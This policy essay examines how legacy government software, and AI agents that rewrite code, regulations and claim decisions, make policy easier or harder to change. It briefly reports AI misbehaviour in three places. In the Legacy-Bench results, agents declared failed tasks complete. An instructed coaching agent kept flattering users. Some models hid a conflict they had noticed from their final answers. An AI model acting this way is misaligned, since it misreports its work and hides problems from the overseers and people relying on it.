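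In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), David answered demands for proof that lock-in is costly. His example was the millennium bug, which arose because programs stored only the last two digits of the year. He put the likely cost of repairs at $300 billion. The economist Deirdre McCloskey thought that was small beside the world economy, but it is large compared with the benefit of storing two fewer digits. The bug closely parallels encoded rules, because programmers made a minor design decision and other people had to pay for it decades later.

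Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, observes that the term has grown to cover almost any process in which someone can claim to find increasing returns. A late reform shows path dependence only if an earlier choice made the alternatives harder to adopt. The Dutch repairs meet that test because each one postponed the replacement of the old software, but the late federal rules on Medicaid do not.

### Is the IT department a veto player?

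In political science, a veto player is a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the law. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) includes both those established by a constitution, such as the US president and the two houses of Congress, and the parties in a governing coalition, each of which can block a bill. Large changes are harder when there are more veto players, when their views are further apart, and when each is more united internally. The United States and Italy have many veto players, while Britain and Greece have one.

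A British government should therefore be able to change benefits quickly, and it did so with Universal Credit. The same government could not do this with the older benefits in March 2020, even though no other party or chamber was blocking it, so veto players alone can't explain the difference.

Calling the IT department another veto player would still be misleading. A hostile senator blocks a reform because she prefers the existing policy, whereas a programmer may like the reform but need a year to deliver it. More time or better tools could help the programmer but would not change the senator's mind.

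A better comparison is with Tsebelis's agenda setters, who make take-it-or-leave-it proposals to the veto players and can pick the option they like best among those the veto players would accept. Officials who tell a minister which options the system can deliver have some of that power, particularly when she cannot check their advice. Dutch members of parliament were in the same position as such a minister when the ministry told them which amendments were feasible.

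Delay also gives the real veto players more chances to stop a reform. If a new coalition or parliament has a 20 percent chance of abandoning the reform in each year of waiting, it has only a 51 percent chance of surviving three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The Dutch wealth tax reform ran into this problem in the Senate.

Policy that is slow to change because of a computer system may still be unpredictable. The usual view, which *Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* describes, is that countries with many veto players adapt slowly but can commit to a policy, so people can rely on it. In the Dutch case, the start of the new tax has moved four times, and investors still don't know exactly what the rules will be.

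### Who gets to the front of the queue

Somebody has to decide which reforms the programmers work on first, and research on American local government suggests that the decision will usually favour people who already have power. Kraemer and King cite several studies for this reinforcement finding, including the 1982 book *Computers and Politics* by James Danziger, William Dutton, Rob Kling and Kenneth Kraemer.

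Kraemer and Dutton's 1979 study of 42 cities considered rival predictions that computers would favour professional managers, technical experts or elected politicians, or would benefit all of them together. City managers gained influence in about 27 percent of the cities, planners in about the same share and mayors in 19 percent. Officials in the same city did not tend to gain together. Who already ran each city better explained the pattern.

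Staffing followed a similar pattern. According to Kraemer and King, middle managers who controlled decisions about computers tended to use them to add middle managers, while top managers tended to use them to cut middle managers. In *The Political Character of Computing Developments*, Kling and Kraemer (1981) concluded that computing seemed to give more choices to senior administrators than to citizens.

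These findings support Weizenbaum's view that computers help existing institutions survive, but people in power do not always want to keep existing policy. New Zealand's ministers used their new system to launch schemes within months, and Australian officials used software to introduce an unlawful new rule. Agre (2002), writing about the internet and politics, proposed an "amplification" model in which people use technology to pursue goals their institution already has. This model fits both countries better than the idea that computers preserve the status quo.

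On either account, a reform with powerful supporters should get priority. The Medicaid work requirement had the support of the president and Congress, along with generous federal funding. A committee of MPs supported people on the older British benefits, but the government did not share the committee's aim. Courts can sometimes make up for a lack of political power. The Dutch government made room for poor single-earner households in an otherwise full programme after a high court ruled on the matter.

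The evidence on reinforcement is old. Kraemer and Dutton collected their data in 1976, when most cities made little use of computers for planning or management. Kraemer and King acknowledge that much of the research predates the 1990s, but they reply that it examined how computers changed particular tasks, which should matter more than the type of machine.

### Would a paper office have been faster?

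Governments also change rules slowly for reasons unrelated to software. US lawyers call one version of this problem ossified rulemaking. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) summarises a 1992 article by the legal scholar Thomas McGarity, who argued that procedures, compulsory analyses and outside reviews had built up until agencies avoided updating their rules and relied more on guidance documents and informal enforcement. Ministers who choose a parameter change to stay out of the implementation queue are responding to a similar incentive.

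The two kinds of delay can add up. Because the federal rules on Medicaid came late, a state that worked entirely on paper would also have had little time to print forms and train staff. Its caseworkers might then have had to check the working hours of hundreds of thousands of people by hand.

Complicated law can also make software look worse than it is. In a 2024 review for the legal website Jotwell, Rebecca Tushnet notes that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, had nine definitions of a "group" of doctors. A paper office would have to keep track of all nine too. Tushnet points out that removing an old category can cause inconsistencies in other systems that rely on it. Since the oldest programs often apply the oldest and most amended laws, some of the difference between old and new systems comes from the laws themselves. New Zealand simplified its policies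 as it moved them to the new system, so it isn't clear how much of the later speed came from the software.

A lack of automation can also hold up reform. Tushnet writes that when California decided to expunge felony records for marijuana offences, people had to apply for expungement themselves and the state's records were incomplete. A good database and an automatic process would have brought the reform's benefits to more people.

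Publicity also makes failures seem more common than they are. Suppose an agency attempts 100 changes a year and two of them fail. If newspapers report both failures and one success, two of the three changes readers hear about failed, while the true failure rate is 2 percent. Nine well-documented cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often software obstructs reform, though they can show how it does so.

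### "The system cannot do it"

People can use a technical limit as a convenient excuse, but they can also be honestly mistaken about one. Jennifer Pahlka, who worked on government technology in the White House, gives an example of such a mistake in an article for the Niskanen Center. The defence company Raytheon was writing software for GPS satellites, and the project was late and over budget. The engineers could have used a simple standard method to move data between the satellites and ground stations, but they sent it through a complicated piece of software called an enterprise service bus, which made it arrive too late to be useful.

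They knew the bus was a bad idea, but their contract required it. The contract followed an Air Force policy, which followed a Defense Department policy, which followed a 434-page federal document from 1999. That document mentioned the bus five times, only in charts and diagrams, and no law required it. Officials at each level had treated the suggestion as a little more binding than the level above had. To remove the requirement, dozens of people would have had to risk their jobs over a technical question most of them didn't understand, and any one of them could say no. Pahlka calls this a "vetocracy".

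These officials sincerely but mistakenly believed that the bus was compulsory, so sincerity is a poor test of whether a technical claim is true. It is more useful to know when officials first made the claim and whether it helped them. The British emails of March 2020 are more convincing than the New Zealand tax agency's complaints about its computers, because the emails came before any decision, while the agency wanted money to replace the computers.

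Specific claims are also easier to check. If a department says a change will take eight months and cost $5 million, an independent engineer with access to the code can test the estimate, and the legislature can decide whether to pay. They have nothing to examine if the department just says the change is "not feasible." In the Dutch case, that phrase sometimes meant only that officials had not had time to look for a workaround.

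### Which agencies are most likely to get stuck

A shortage of people who know the system well enough to change it, which held back the Dutch tax authority, is the best-supported warning sign. Newer systems can have the same problem, since Universal Credit's technical teams were also overstretched in 2020. The fewer people who can safely change an agency's code, the longer changes have to wait, whatever language the code is written in.

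A system's age is easier for outsiders to find out, and older systems did worse in both Britain and New Zealand. But age seems to matter mainly because, over decades, software acquires undocumented links and the people who knew about them leave. Even a new system can fail, as Colorado's eligibility system did when it began applying hundreds of wrong rules.

Ownership of a system is a weaker predictor of speed than it might seem. The Dutch authority and the British department controlled their own old systems and were slow, while New Zealand's agency bought a package from an American company and became faster. A contractor becomes a problem when only it understands the code and the contract lets it set the price of every change. Some American states may discover this after accepting discounts for the Medicaid work.

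Good tests should help because much of the delay comes from fear of breaking something else. If the British department had been able to rerun thousands of sample cases overnight, it might have risked a mid-year change to the older benefits. None of the nine cases compares two agencies that differ only in their tests, so this argument relies more on engineering judgment than on data.

These conditions also tend to occur together. An old system often has few experts and poor tests, and nine cases are too few to separate their effects.

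The loss of a manual fallback is different because it makes the wait for programming more harmful without making it longer. The invented reform discussed earlier was worth nothing after three years in the queue. If staff could deliver 40 percent of its benefit by hand in the meantime, they would add $12 million, minus their wages. Manual processing works best for small groups and simple instructions, such as the one considered for self-isolating claimants in Britain. Staff could hardly have calculated a weekly increase by hand for the 1.8 million people on the older benefits. But many reforms affect far fewer people, and an agency that has kept some experienced caseworkers can start on those while the programmers catch up.

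## AI agents that rewrite software and regulations: ways they could make policy easier to change

The Dutch tax authority could not find enough people who knew Cool:Gen, and British officials feared that changing one benefit rate would break others. AI agents might help with both problems, because they can work on old code without years of training in it and can write and run thousands of tests overnight. Officials have also started using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on regulations themselves. The most ambitious was an American plan to use one to eliminate half of all federal rules within seven months.

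### Replacing an old benefit program step by step

Imagine that the heating allowance has run for thirty years on a COBOL program, and that the agency asks a team of agents, supervised by a few engineers, to replace it. The work would go roughly like this:

1. Recover the old program's behaviour. The agents go through the code, the database and the nightly schedules, and write down what the program does in each situation. That includes rules nobody documented, such as how it treats two-weekly pay.
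2. Write tests. The agents run the old program on past claims and record the results. The new program passes a test if it pays the same person the same amount.
3. Translate the code into a modern language. The agents can move the income limit from forty places into one table with dates, and rerun the tests after every change.
4. Run both programs in parallel. For some months each program processes every live claim, while the agency keeps paying what the old one calculates. Engineers investigate any differences.
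5. Switch over. The agency starts paying from the new program, perhaps one region at a time, and keeps the old one ready in case of trouble.

Agents should speed up the first three steps most. The parallel run depends more on the calendar, because some parts of a benefit program, such as the annual increase, run only once a year. The agency can replay past years to save time, but a replay won't reveal problems with the live data that employers and banks send.

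If the allowance has 2 million claimants and the programs disagree about only 0.1 percent of them, someone still has to explain 2,000 cases a month. Many will have the same cause. COBOL normally drops fractions of a cent unless the programmer tells it to round, so a payment that works out at $61.238 becomes $61.23 in the old program and might become $61.24 in the new one. Agents could sort the 2,000 cases into a few groups by cause, and the engineers could settle each group as a whole.

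Some differences raise legal questions, because the error may be in the old program. If agents had faithfully copied Colorado's eligibility system, they would have preserved hundreds of unlawful rules, and every test based on the old results would have passed. The agency also needs tests that policy experts write from the statute, as Citron recommended. Without them, the new code keeps the old reading of the law, although a later government could at least find and change that reading more easily.

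### How good the models are at old code

AI models did poorly on Factory's *Legacy-Bench*, a set of tasks in old programming languages. Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 18.1 percent of the COBOL tasks. In 97 percent of failures across all the models, the agent finished as if it had succeeded. Factory sells coding agents, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

Newer models do much better. Smith's *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (2026) reports that OpenAI's latest models mostly pass the company's COBOL migration tests. Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) measures whether models can rewrite working programs in another language. At the end of October, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored just under 70 percent, and models from Google and OpenAI were about two points behind. These benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap between 18 and 70 percent doesn't measure progress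 on COBOL.

A benefits agency should care more about whether it can detect failures than about the 30 percent failure rate. If the tests catch a wrong translation, the agents can easily try again. If they don't, the agency may underpay pensioners for months before anyone complains. Smith similarly warns that translating the code is only half the challenge, and that teams must also preserve business logic, exact arithmetic and the system's everyday behavior.

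### The plan to rewrite Social Security's software

The US Social Security Administration pays retirement and disability benefits to about 70 million people, using software with more than 60 million lines of COBOL. In March 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team that President Trump had created and Elon Musk led, reportedly planned to move all of that code to another language within months (SiliconANGLE, *DOGE reportedly planning to rewrite Social Security Administration's software*, 2025). According to Wired's original report, as excerpted in The Jackpot's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Code Base in Months*, DOGE would probably need generative AI to translate the code so quickly, and even minor changes could cause cascading failures.

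At that speed, checking the code would have been harder than producing it. To translate 60 million lines in six months, agents would have to translate about 330,000 a day. Even if only one line in 10,000 came out wrong, the new system would start with 6,000 errors in code that calculates people's pensions. Democratic senators Warren and Wyden warned the agency's commissioner that a rushed job could lose critical data and disrupt payments.

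DOGE never really tested the idea. ProPublica interviewed more than 35 current and former officials and staff later in 2025 and reported that the team had not modernised the old software. Some officials had welcomed the newcomers and taped a 20-foot diagram of the agency's systems to the wall of the team's office. One of DOGE's young programmers spent part of his first days tracing the connections, but the team's leaders had made finding fraud their top priority.

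Modernisation lost out to another priority, as it often had in the Netherlands. DOGE and the agency's leaders also made a later attempt harder by pressing career staff to leave. About 5,500 had left by the time ProPublica published its account, and only a few programmers had understood the core code to begin with. AI agents can recover what a program does, but the agency still needs experienced people to judge whether it should do that. The Social Security Administration's *A Historic Year* (May 2026) celebrated a year of "digital transformation", which could equally mean better websites or a new core system.

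The Social Security plan is therefore weak evidence about what agents can or can't do. New Zealand's tax agency remains the best example of a successful replacement, and it did not use AI agents.

### From statute to code

Agents could also help with each new reform by turning the amended law into code. Digital Government Hub's *Digitizing Policy + Rules as Code* describes the Policy2Code Prototyping Challenge, which invited teams to try this with the rules of American benefit programmes. Georgetown University's Beeck Center ran experiments for *AI-Powered Rules as Code* and concluded that models could help draft coded rules but that experts still had to check them.

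Models have improved since then. Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues (2026), in *Unsnarling the Red Tape*, write that earlier models needed extensive expert validation and that recent ones extract rules from complicated regulations much more reliably. They don't give an error rate, and for benefits the rate matters a great deal because the mistakes add up. Suppose a programme has 100 rules and the chance of coding each one correctly is independent of the others:

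| Chance that one rule is right | Chance that all 100 are right |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A model that is right 98 percent of the time would therefore produce a faulty program in most attempts. Human programmers also make mistakes, as they did in Colorado. An agency could also have several models code each rule separately and have a person review only the rules on which the models disagree, though this would miss any mistake that all the models make.

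Some statutes can't be translated correctly into code. Chaudhri and colleagues mention a Utah law that the state's supreme court found "entirely inoperable" because its commands contradicted each other. A programmer who noticed this would ask a lawyer, but an agent that has to deliver working code might pick one command and continue. The agency should therefore instruct it to list the points that the law leaves undecided.

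For the household version of the heating allowance, agents could probably write the new logic, form and letters within days, but the agency would still have to ask claimants who lives with whom.

Automation can also reduce the pressure for reform. If agents fill in a pointless form for every applicant, fewer people will campaign against it, much as Weizenbaum thought computers had let banks avoid decentralising. Chaudhri and colleagues also warn that applying computational tools blindly "may entrench inefficiencies", and recommend first asking whether a regulation needs reform or only an easier way to comply.

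### SweetREX and the default to delete

American agencies write regulations under powers Congress gives them by statute. To repeal one, an agency usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comments, respond to the important ones, issue a final rule and explain the reasons for it. Anyone the repeal harms can challenge it in court.

DOGE associates at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) built a tool called SweetREX to speed this up. beSpacific's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming*, an excerpt from a Wired report, names Christopher Sweet as the main developer. Sweet, who was until recently a third-year student at the University of Chicago, told colleagues that the tool relied mainly on Google's Gemini models. SweetREX compares each section of a regulation with the statutes behind it and recommends keeping the section or deleting all or part of it. After staff review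 the recommendations, the tool drafts the repeal documents, groups the public comments by argument and drafts the final rule.

The advocacy group Democracy Forward obtained the instructions for reviewers through freedom of information requests. In these documents, released as HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, the review starts from the position that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". Staff work through a spreadsheet with one row for each section:

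| SweetREX's finding | If the reviewer agrees | If the reviewer disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Statute requires the section | Keep it, but look for parts to delete | Delete it and give a reason in about one sentence |
| Statute does not require the section | Delete it, with no further review of the content | Keep it, give reasons in three or four sentences, then look for parts to delete |

Keeping a section against the tool's advice takes the most work. Writing three or four sentences is easy for one rule, but the work adds up over hundreds, especially for staff who have to finish in a couple of weeks and know which answer their superiors want. Automation bias, which Citron described in caseworkers, would also push reviewers to accept the tool's recommendations to delete.

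This default has a reasonable defence. Chaudhri and colleagues argue that agencies usually get more blame for allowing something harmful than for blocking something useful, so they add rules more readily than they remove them. Making staff justify old rules could correct that tendency. Staff and lawyers also kept the final decision and could exclude a section if, for example, another repeal already covered it.

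The test itself is more questionable, because a statute often permits a regulation without requiring it. If the heating act allowed the minister to make landlords repair broken heaters, a regulation requiring those repairs would fail the test, even though the legislature had deliberately left the choice to the minister. A minister may lawfully repeal such a regulation, but that is a policy decision, and labeling the regulation "not statutorily required" makes the repeal look like a legal technicality.

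Some of SweetREX's nine criteria explicitly require policy judgments, such as whether a rule's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits, or whether it impedes innovation. But the slide on the model's inputs lists only statutory material, not court decisions or data on costs and benefits.

SweetREX also helps much less with reforms than with repeals. Reviewers can suggest small wording changes that follow from a deletion, but they have to make major revisions themselves in the draft documents. They may mark a section for a substantive rewrite only "as a last resort". An official who wanted to base an allowance on household income instead of individual income would get little help from it.

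### 100,000 rules by January 2026

A DOGE presentation dated 1 July 2025 set out a plan to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and eliminate roughly 100,000 of them by 20 January 2026, according to a Washington Post report excerpted by Lambert in *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*. DOGE estimated the economic benefits at $3.3 trillion a year, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thought the estimate looked logically flawed.

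According to the presentation, HUD had used the tool to decide on 1,083 sections in under two weeks. If the figure of 200,000 regulations also counts sections, thirteen agencies working at that pace could have completed the first stage of the plan, sorting them all, by the deadline.

One HUD employee who took part told the Post that the tool had made several errors. In some places it marked a regulation as going beyond the statute when, according to the employee, "the AI read the language wrong" and the regulation was correct. Under SweetREX's rules, a reviewer who missed such an error would have approved the deletion simply by agreeing with the tool. Nobody has published an error rate, which HUD could have estimated by having lawyers check a random sample of the 1,083 sections without seeing the tool's answers.

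The government repealed far less than DOGE had planned. It reported 646 deregulatory actions for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion* (2026) found that 428 of these concerned guidance, policy letters and internal documents, which are much easier to withdraw than regulations. The other 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations, mostly by deleting rules for obsolete programmes. The Department of Agriculture took credit for cutting tobacco rules for programmes that Congress had ended more than 20 years earlier.

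These figures end almost four months before DOGE's deadline, and one action can delete many rules, so 218 and 100,000 are not directly comparable. Still, the difference is too large for either fact to explain. Fox Business' *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations* (2026) reports that the government's 2026 plan includes 702 deregulatory actions, up from 482 the year before. Even if agencies complete all of them, the 702 actions and the earlier 218 would have to remove more than 100 rules each, on average, to reach the target.

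It is also unclear whether SweetREX contributed to any repeal. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled 'regulation extermination' tool to HUD* reports that a person familiar with the documents could not tell from them whether HUD had written or rescinded any rule on the tool's advice, and that HUD did not list the tool in its inventory of AI uses. Orrick's *HUD withdraws eight fair housing guidance documents as part of deregulatory review* (2026) reports that one of HUD's criteria for withdrawing the documents was whether statute prescribed them. That criterion resembles SweetREX's test, but lawyers could easily have applied it without AI.

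The larger change in 2025 was that agencies issued fewer new rules, which doesn't require AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counted 43 economically significant final rules, down from 129 in 2024, when the outgoing government was hurrying to finish its own. American Action Forum's *The Deregulation Scorecard* (2026) also concluded that the government had mainly held down new costs rather than reduced old ones.

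### Why repeal stayed slow

In its presentation, DOGE promised to cut rulemaking time by more than 90 percent. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that its assumptions about reviewing public comments were "wildly incorrect", because the work often took weeks even when the department was in a hurry. The possible savings could therefore have been larger than DOGE thought, but the error also suggests that the tool's designers didn't know what the work involved.

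Most of the remaining time goes on steps that drafting software can't shorten. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the White House, reviews important rules both when an agency proposes them and when it finishes them. Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues (2026), in *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, report that in October 2025 the office cut its maximum review time for many repeals from 120 days to 28, and to 14 for rules that agencies consider plainly unlawful. Here is an invented repeal in which each review takes the maximum time, rounded to months:

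| Stage | Without AI | With AI drafting | With AI drafting and shorter reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and drafting | 4 months | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| White House review of the proposal | 4 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| Public comment | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| Analysing comments and writing the final rule | 4 months | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| White House review of the final rule | 4 months | 4 months | 1 month |
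| Total | 18 months | 11 months | 5 months |

In this example, the shorter reviews save almost as much time as the AI, but they leave less time to catch the AI's mistakes. In the earlier formula for a reform's value, agents lower *C*, the cost of building the reform, and the part of the wait *w* that people spend on programming or drafting. They do little to shorten delays caused by legal procedure, testing or political disagreement.

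The White House also told agencies to repeal unlawful rules without inviting comments, but agencies mostly kept to the usual procedure for their most important repeals, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook*. A separate order directed 11 agencies to attach expiry dates to potentially all their rules under certain statutes. After a year, only two had issued rules in response. One chose 53 largely obsolete or redundant rules, and the other, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, decided that most of its regulations should stay.

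Agencies had good reason to be careful, because a court can overturn a badly reasoned repeal and force the agency to start again. Former officials quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* warn that courts could also overturn rules that agencies wrote with AI. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, describes a related concern that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend. An official who accepted a model's reading of a statute may struggle to give a judge any reason for it beyond the model's output.

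Opponents of a change can use agents too. An agency must answer significant objections, and a campaign group with a good model could produce hundreds of detailed objections in an afternoon. The agency's model could sort them, but lawyers would still have to decide which deserved an answer. Agencies may also lack people for this work. Experts at an event covered by Government Executive (2025) said that using AI well requires skilled staff, and that many public technology workers had recently lost their jobs or left.

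### Rules that adjust themselves

In *The Agentic State* (2025), Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, and his co-authors argue that governments should do more than speed up the present process. They propose that governments adjust rules continuously, with AI agents tracking the results, instead of leaving them fixed until somebody passes an amendment.

The case for agents is strongest when only a parameter, such as a payment amount, needs to change. A legislature that wants a heating allowance to cover a third of a typical winter bill could let an agent set the amount each month, between $40 and $90. If fuel prices rose sharply, the payment could go from $60 to $80 within weeks. This arrangement would have better protected British claimants in 2022, who had to live on rates that staff had programmed many months earlier. It would also be a fairly modest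 step, since many governments already raise benefits once a year by a fixed formula.

Continuous structural change would be much harder to justify. An agent might find that the agency could save money by counting lodgers as members of the household, but whether lodgers should count is a political question that better data can't settle. Frequent changes also create work for payroll companies and banks, which have to update their software. They could adapt faster if they used agents too, but families would still struggle to plan around a benefit that changed every month.

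The agent's goal would matter more than any single adjustment. An official who quietly changed the target from a third of the bill to a quarter would cut the allowance for everyone, yet each monthly figure would still look neutrally calculated. A legislature that delegates adjustments should therefore write the goal and the limits into the act and require the agency to publish every change with the data behind it.

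### Who gains when the executive can change rules cheaply

So far, the tools for changing regulations belong mostly to the executive branch. According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Department of Transportation reportedly planned to write proposed rules with Gemini, and the Treasury reported a tool that finds regulations to rescind and drafts the documents. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* describes fears among transportation staff that they would be left to "proofread this machine product". If that happened, political appointees could pursue a policy with less help from career officials, who are often the first to notice a legal problem.

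The executive branch already makes most of the rules. Dobkin and colleagues point out that in 2025, American agencies issued 2,441 regulations while Congress passed 68 laws. If AI agents made regulations easier to change but laws no easier to pass, that gap would widen. A president could change more policy without Congress, and Congress would find it harder to track the changes.

A later president could use the same tools to restore the rules an earlier one deleted. Incoming governments already reverse much of their predecessors' guidance, and AI could extend this to regulations. If policy were this easy to change, people would find it hard to rely on. A landlord might replace all of a building's heaters to meet a rule that disappeared the following year. After a few such reversals, landlords would sensibly wait before spending anything.

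Some repeals could last much longer. If the courts agree with an agency that it never had the power to issue a rule, a later government can't simply bring the rule back. Just Security gives the example of the Environmental Protection Agency, which has argued that key sections of the Clean Air Act do not authorise it to control climate pollution. If the courts accept that argument, restoring the rules could require a new act of Congress. A tool that helps agencies find such arguments could therefore make rules easier to repeal and harder to restore.

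Making software easier to change carries a similar risk inside benefit agencies. Slow programming has sometimes protected people by accident, as when states that were not ready for the Medicaid work requirement got permission to postpone its penalties. In Robodebt, officials introduced an unlawful rule through software without asking parliament, and it caused serious harm. With capable agents, officials could do the same thing faster and with fewer programmers who might object.

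All this is a reason to give other institutions the same tools, not to keep software slow to change, since old systems also hold up reforms that legislatures have passed and courts have ordered. French members of parliament can already simulate changes to income tax, and agents could let them test an amendment against the tax office's real code instead of relying on a minister's word that it isn't feasible. Courts could require disclosure of the instructions that agencies give AI models. The public learned of SweetREX's default to delete only because an advocacy group asked for the documents.

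## AI agents that apply the rules: ways they could make policy harder to change

AI agents can also read and decide claims, as caseworkers do. American states have started using AI to process unemployment claims, court cases and permits, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026). Officials still apply most of the policy when an agent only summarises documents, but an agent that decides claims takes over much of that work.

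### Instructions instead of code

If the heating allowance used a claims agent, the agency would write the agent's instructions in ordinary English. For each claim, the language model behind the agent would receive those instructions and the claimant's form and payslips, perhaps with the text of the act and a few worked examples. The model would work out the claimant's income, request anything missing and decide whether to pay, while conventional code would still send the money.

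| | Conventional program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rule is | Code and stored values | Instructions, examples and the model's training |
| Raising the income limit | Change a value and test | Change a sentence and test |
| Counting household income | New logic, form and database links | New instructions, with the agent asking claimants who lives with them |
| Applying a vague standard | Needs a person | The agent can attempt it |
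| The same claim submitted twice | Same result | Possibly different results |

After the switch to household income, the agency could tell the agent to count everyone who lives with the claimant except lodgers, and to ask if the form doesn't show who lives there. The agent could follow this within minutes, much as a caseworker could. The agency would still have to contact existing claimants and test the new instruction, since a mistake in 1 percent of 2 million cases would affect 20,000 people. But some structural changes could become almost as quick as parameter changes, which is a strong reason to doubt that agents will entrench policy. No agency seems to have published a comparison of how long the same reform takes with an agent and with conventional software.

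### Policy that reformers can't find

Editing the instructions may not change everything the agent does. Suppose staff once gave it ten worked examples, all based on individual income. If someone rewrites the instructions for the household reform but forgets the examples, the examples will conflict with the new instructions. Some of the agent's methods may not be written down at all. If the instructions don't mention two-weekly pay, the model will still use some method to convert the cleaner's wages into a monthly income, and staff may never notice that there was a choice.

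Some techniques would hide the policy further. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (2025) trains a model on a policy document so that it no longer needs the full text with each request. When the policy changes, the model gets a note listing what changed. After several reforms, an agency using this method would have a model trained on the old policy and a long list of corrections, which is roughly how many legacy systems grew.

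A model may also fall back on the old law it learned in training. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested this with 115 questions about German statutes that changed after the models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the objection had to be a signed letter, but an email is now enough. The models reached the right outcome this often:

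| What the model could use | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Its training only | 40% | 24% |
| Web search | 47% | 63% |
| Statutes in force on the relevant date | 83% | 83–87% |

Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed would often be right. Neither model got the legal reasoning fully right on any question when it relied only on its training. Giving the models the correct version of the statute fixed most of the wrong outcomes, but their reasoning was still fully right only about half the time.

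That remedy depends on the model following the text it receives, which early models sometimes failed to do. *BLT* (2023) gave Claude 2.1 an amended statute and asked for a passage from it, and the model returned the old wording in 17 of 1,000 attempts. Recent evidence is more reassuring. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had models write sentences from data that contradicted real facts, and their accuracy fell by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale, though a different AI judge put the drop at three to four times that. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) also found that models usually followed the supplied text, although GPT and Claude stuck to what they had learned more often than the others. Gemini and two open-weight models often flagged a conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer, so an official who saw only the answer would not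 know about it.

These two experiments used general facts rather than benefit law. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a test of reform. It tested five models that predict court judgments on 31 kinds of statutory change. The models were reliable when the change should not have affected the judgment, but struggled when it should have. The language models adapted better only when the change was to the sentence imposed, such as a different number of years. The old division between parameter changes and structural changes may therefore still hold in a weaker form, because models can apply a new number more easily than a new condition.

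Models can also apply a new law to cases that an older one governs. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Chinese civil cases from the years after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. All nine scored above 70 percent when the new code governed the case and below 25 percent when an older statute did. A benefits agency still needs the old rule for appeals and backdated claims. Both these results and the German ones may arise because models tend to apply whichever version they have learned best. If so, a reform would be most at risk of being misapplied in its first year or two, and old claims would be at risk later. A short reminder to consider when the events took place raised GPT-5.4's score on the older cases from 24 to 42 percent at its high effort setting.

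Instructions about how an agent should treat people may be harder to enforce than rules about income. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined 17,930 turns of conversation from a trial in which an agent built on GPT-4o helped people think about their careers. The agent obeyed rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. It was also told not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. A reform that tells a claims agent to give people the benefit of the doubt is closer to the instructions about flattery and challenge than to a length limit. The claims agent might keep refusing the same people without triggering an error message.

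Newer models have replaced most of the ones tested in these studies, so the exact error rates are probably out of date. Few tests would show whether the newer models do better. *NitiBench+* (2026) reviewed 53 legal benchmarks and found only nine that recorded which version of a statute the right answer relied on. No one seems to have published a test of a real benefits agent before and after a reform.

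An agency still has better remedies with an AI agent than with a legacy system. A few dozen pages of English instructions are much easier to read than New Zealand's 50 million lines of COBOL. The agency can publish its instructions and examples, give the agent the statute that applied on the date of each claim, and test it on claims invented by policy experts. To check instructions about manner, people will also need to read a sample of real decisions.

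### Losing the people who know the cases

If agents decide the routine claims, an agency has little reason to replace the caseworkers who retire. Any new staff see only the difficult cases and never learn how to handle ordinary ones. After ten years, a minister who wants to change how the rules treat lodgers may find that nobody remembers why the current rule exists. If the agent kept applying the new rule incorrectly, the agency would also struggle to process claims by hand while engineers fixed the problem.

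Experienced staff also notice when a rule produces absurd results. Brookings' *Why AI is just automation* points out that an official who sees that a rule doesn't fit a case can fix the problem or pass it to someone with more authority, while a machine applying the rule has little ability to do either. Managers can ignore staff warnings, as they did in Robodebt, but an agency without such staff may get no warning at all.

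In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He wanted agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. He was talking about AI in general rather than benefit claims, and an adviser at Customs and Border Protection said at the same event that he favoured keeping humans involved. In Rojas's account, the reliance on AI followed the cuts, so the loss of staff is not evidence that AI displaced them.

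Officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, said in July that AI would not replace the people who process claims (Robles, 2026, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*). Democrats in Congress were worried about staffing levels, and one said that some employees had reported incorrect information from the claims technology. If those reports are right, the department still has people who can catch the errors.

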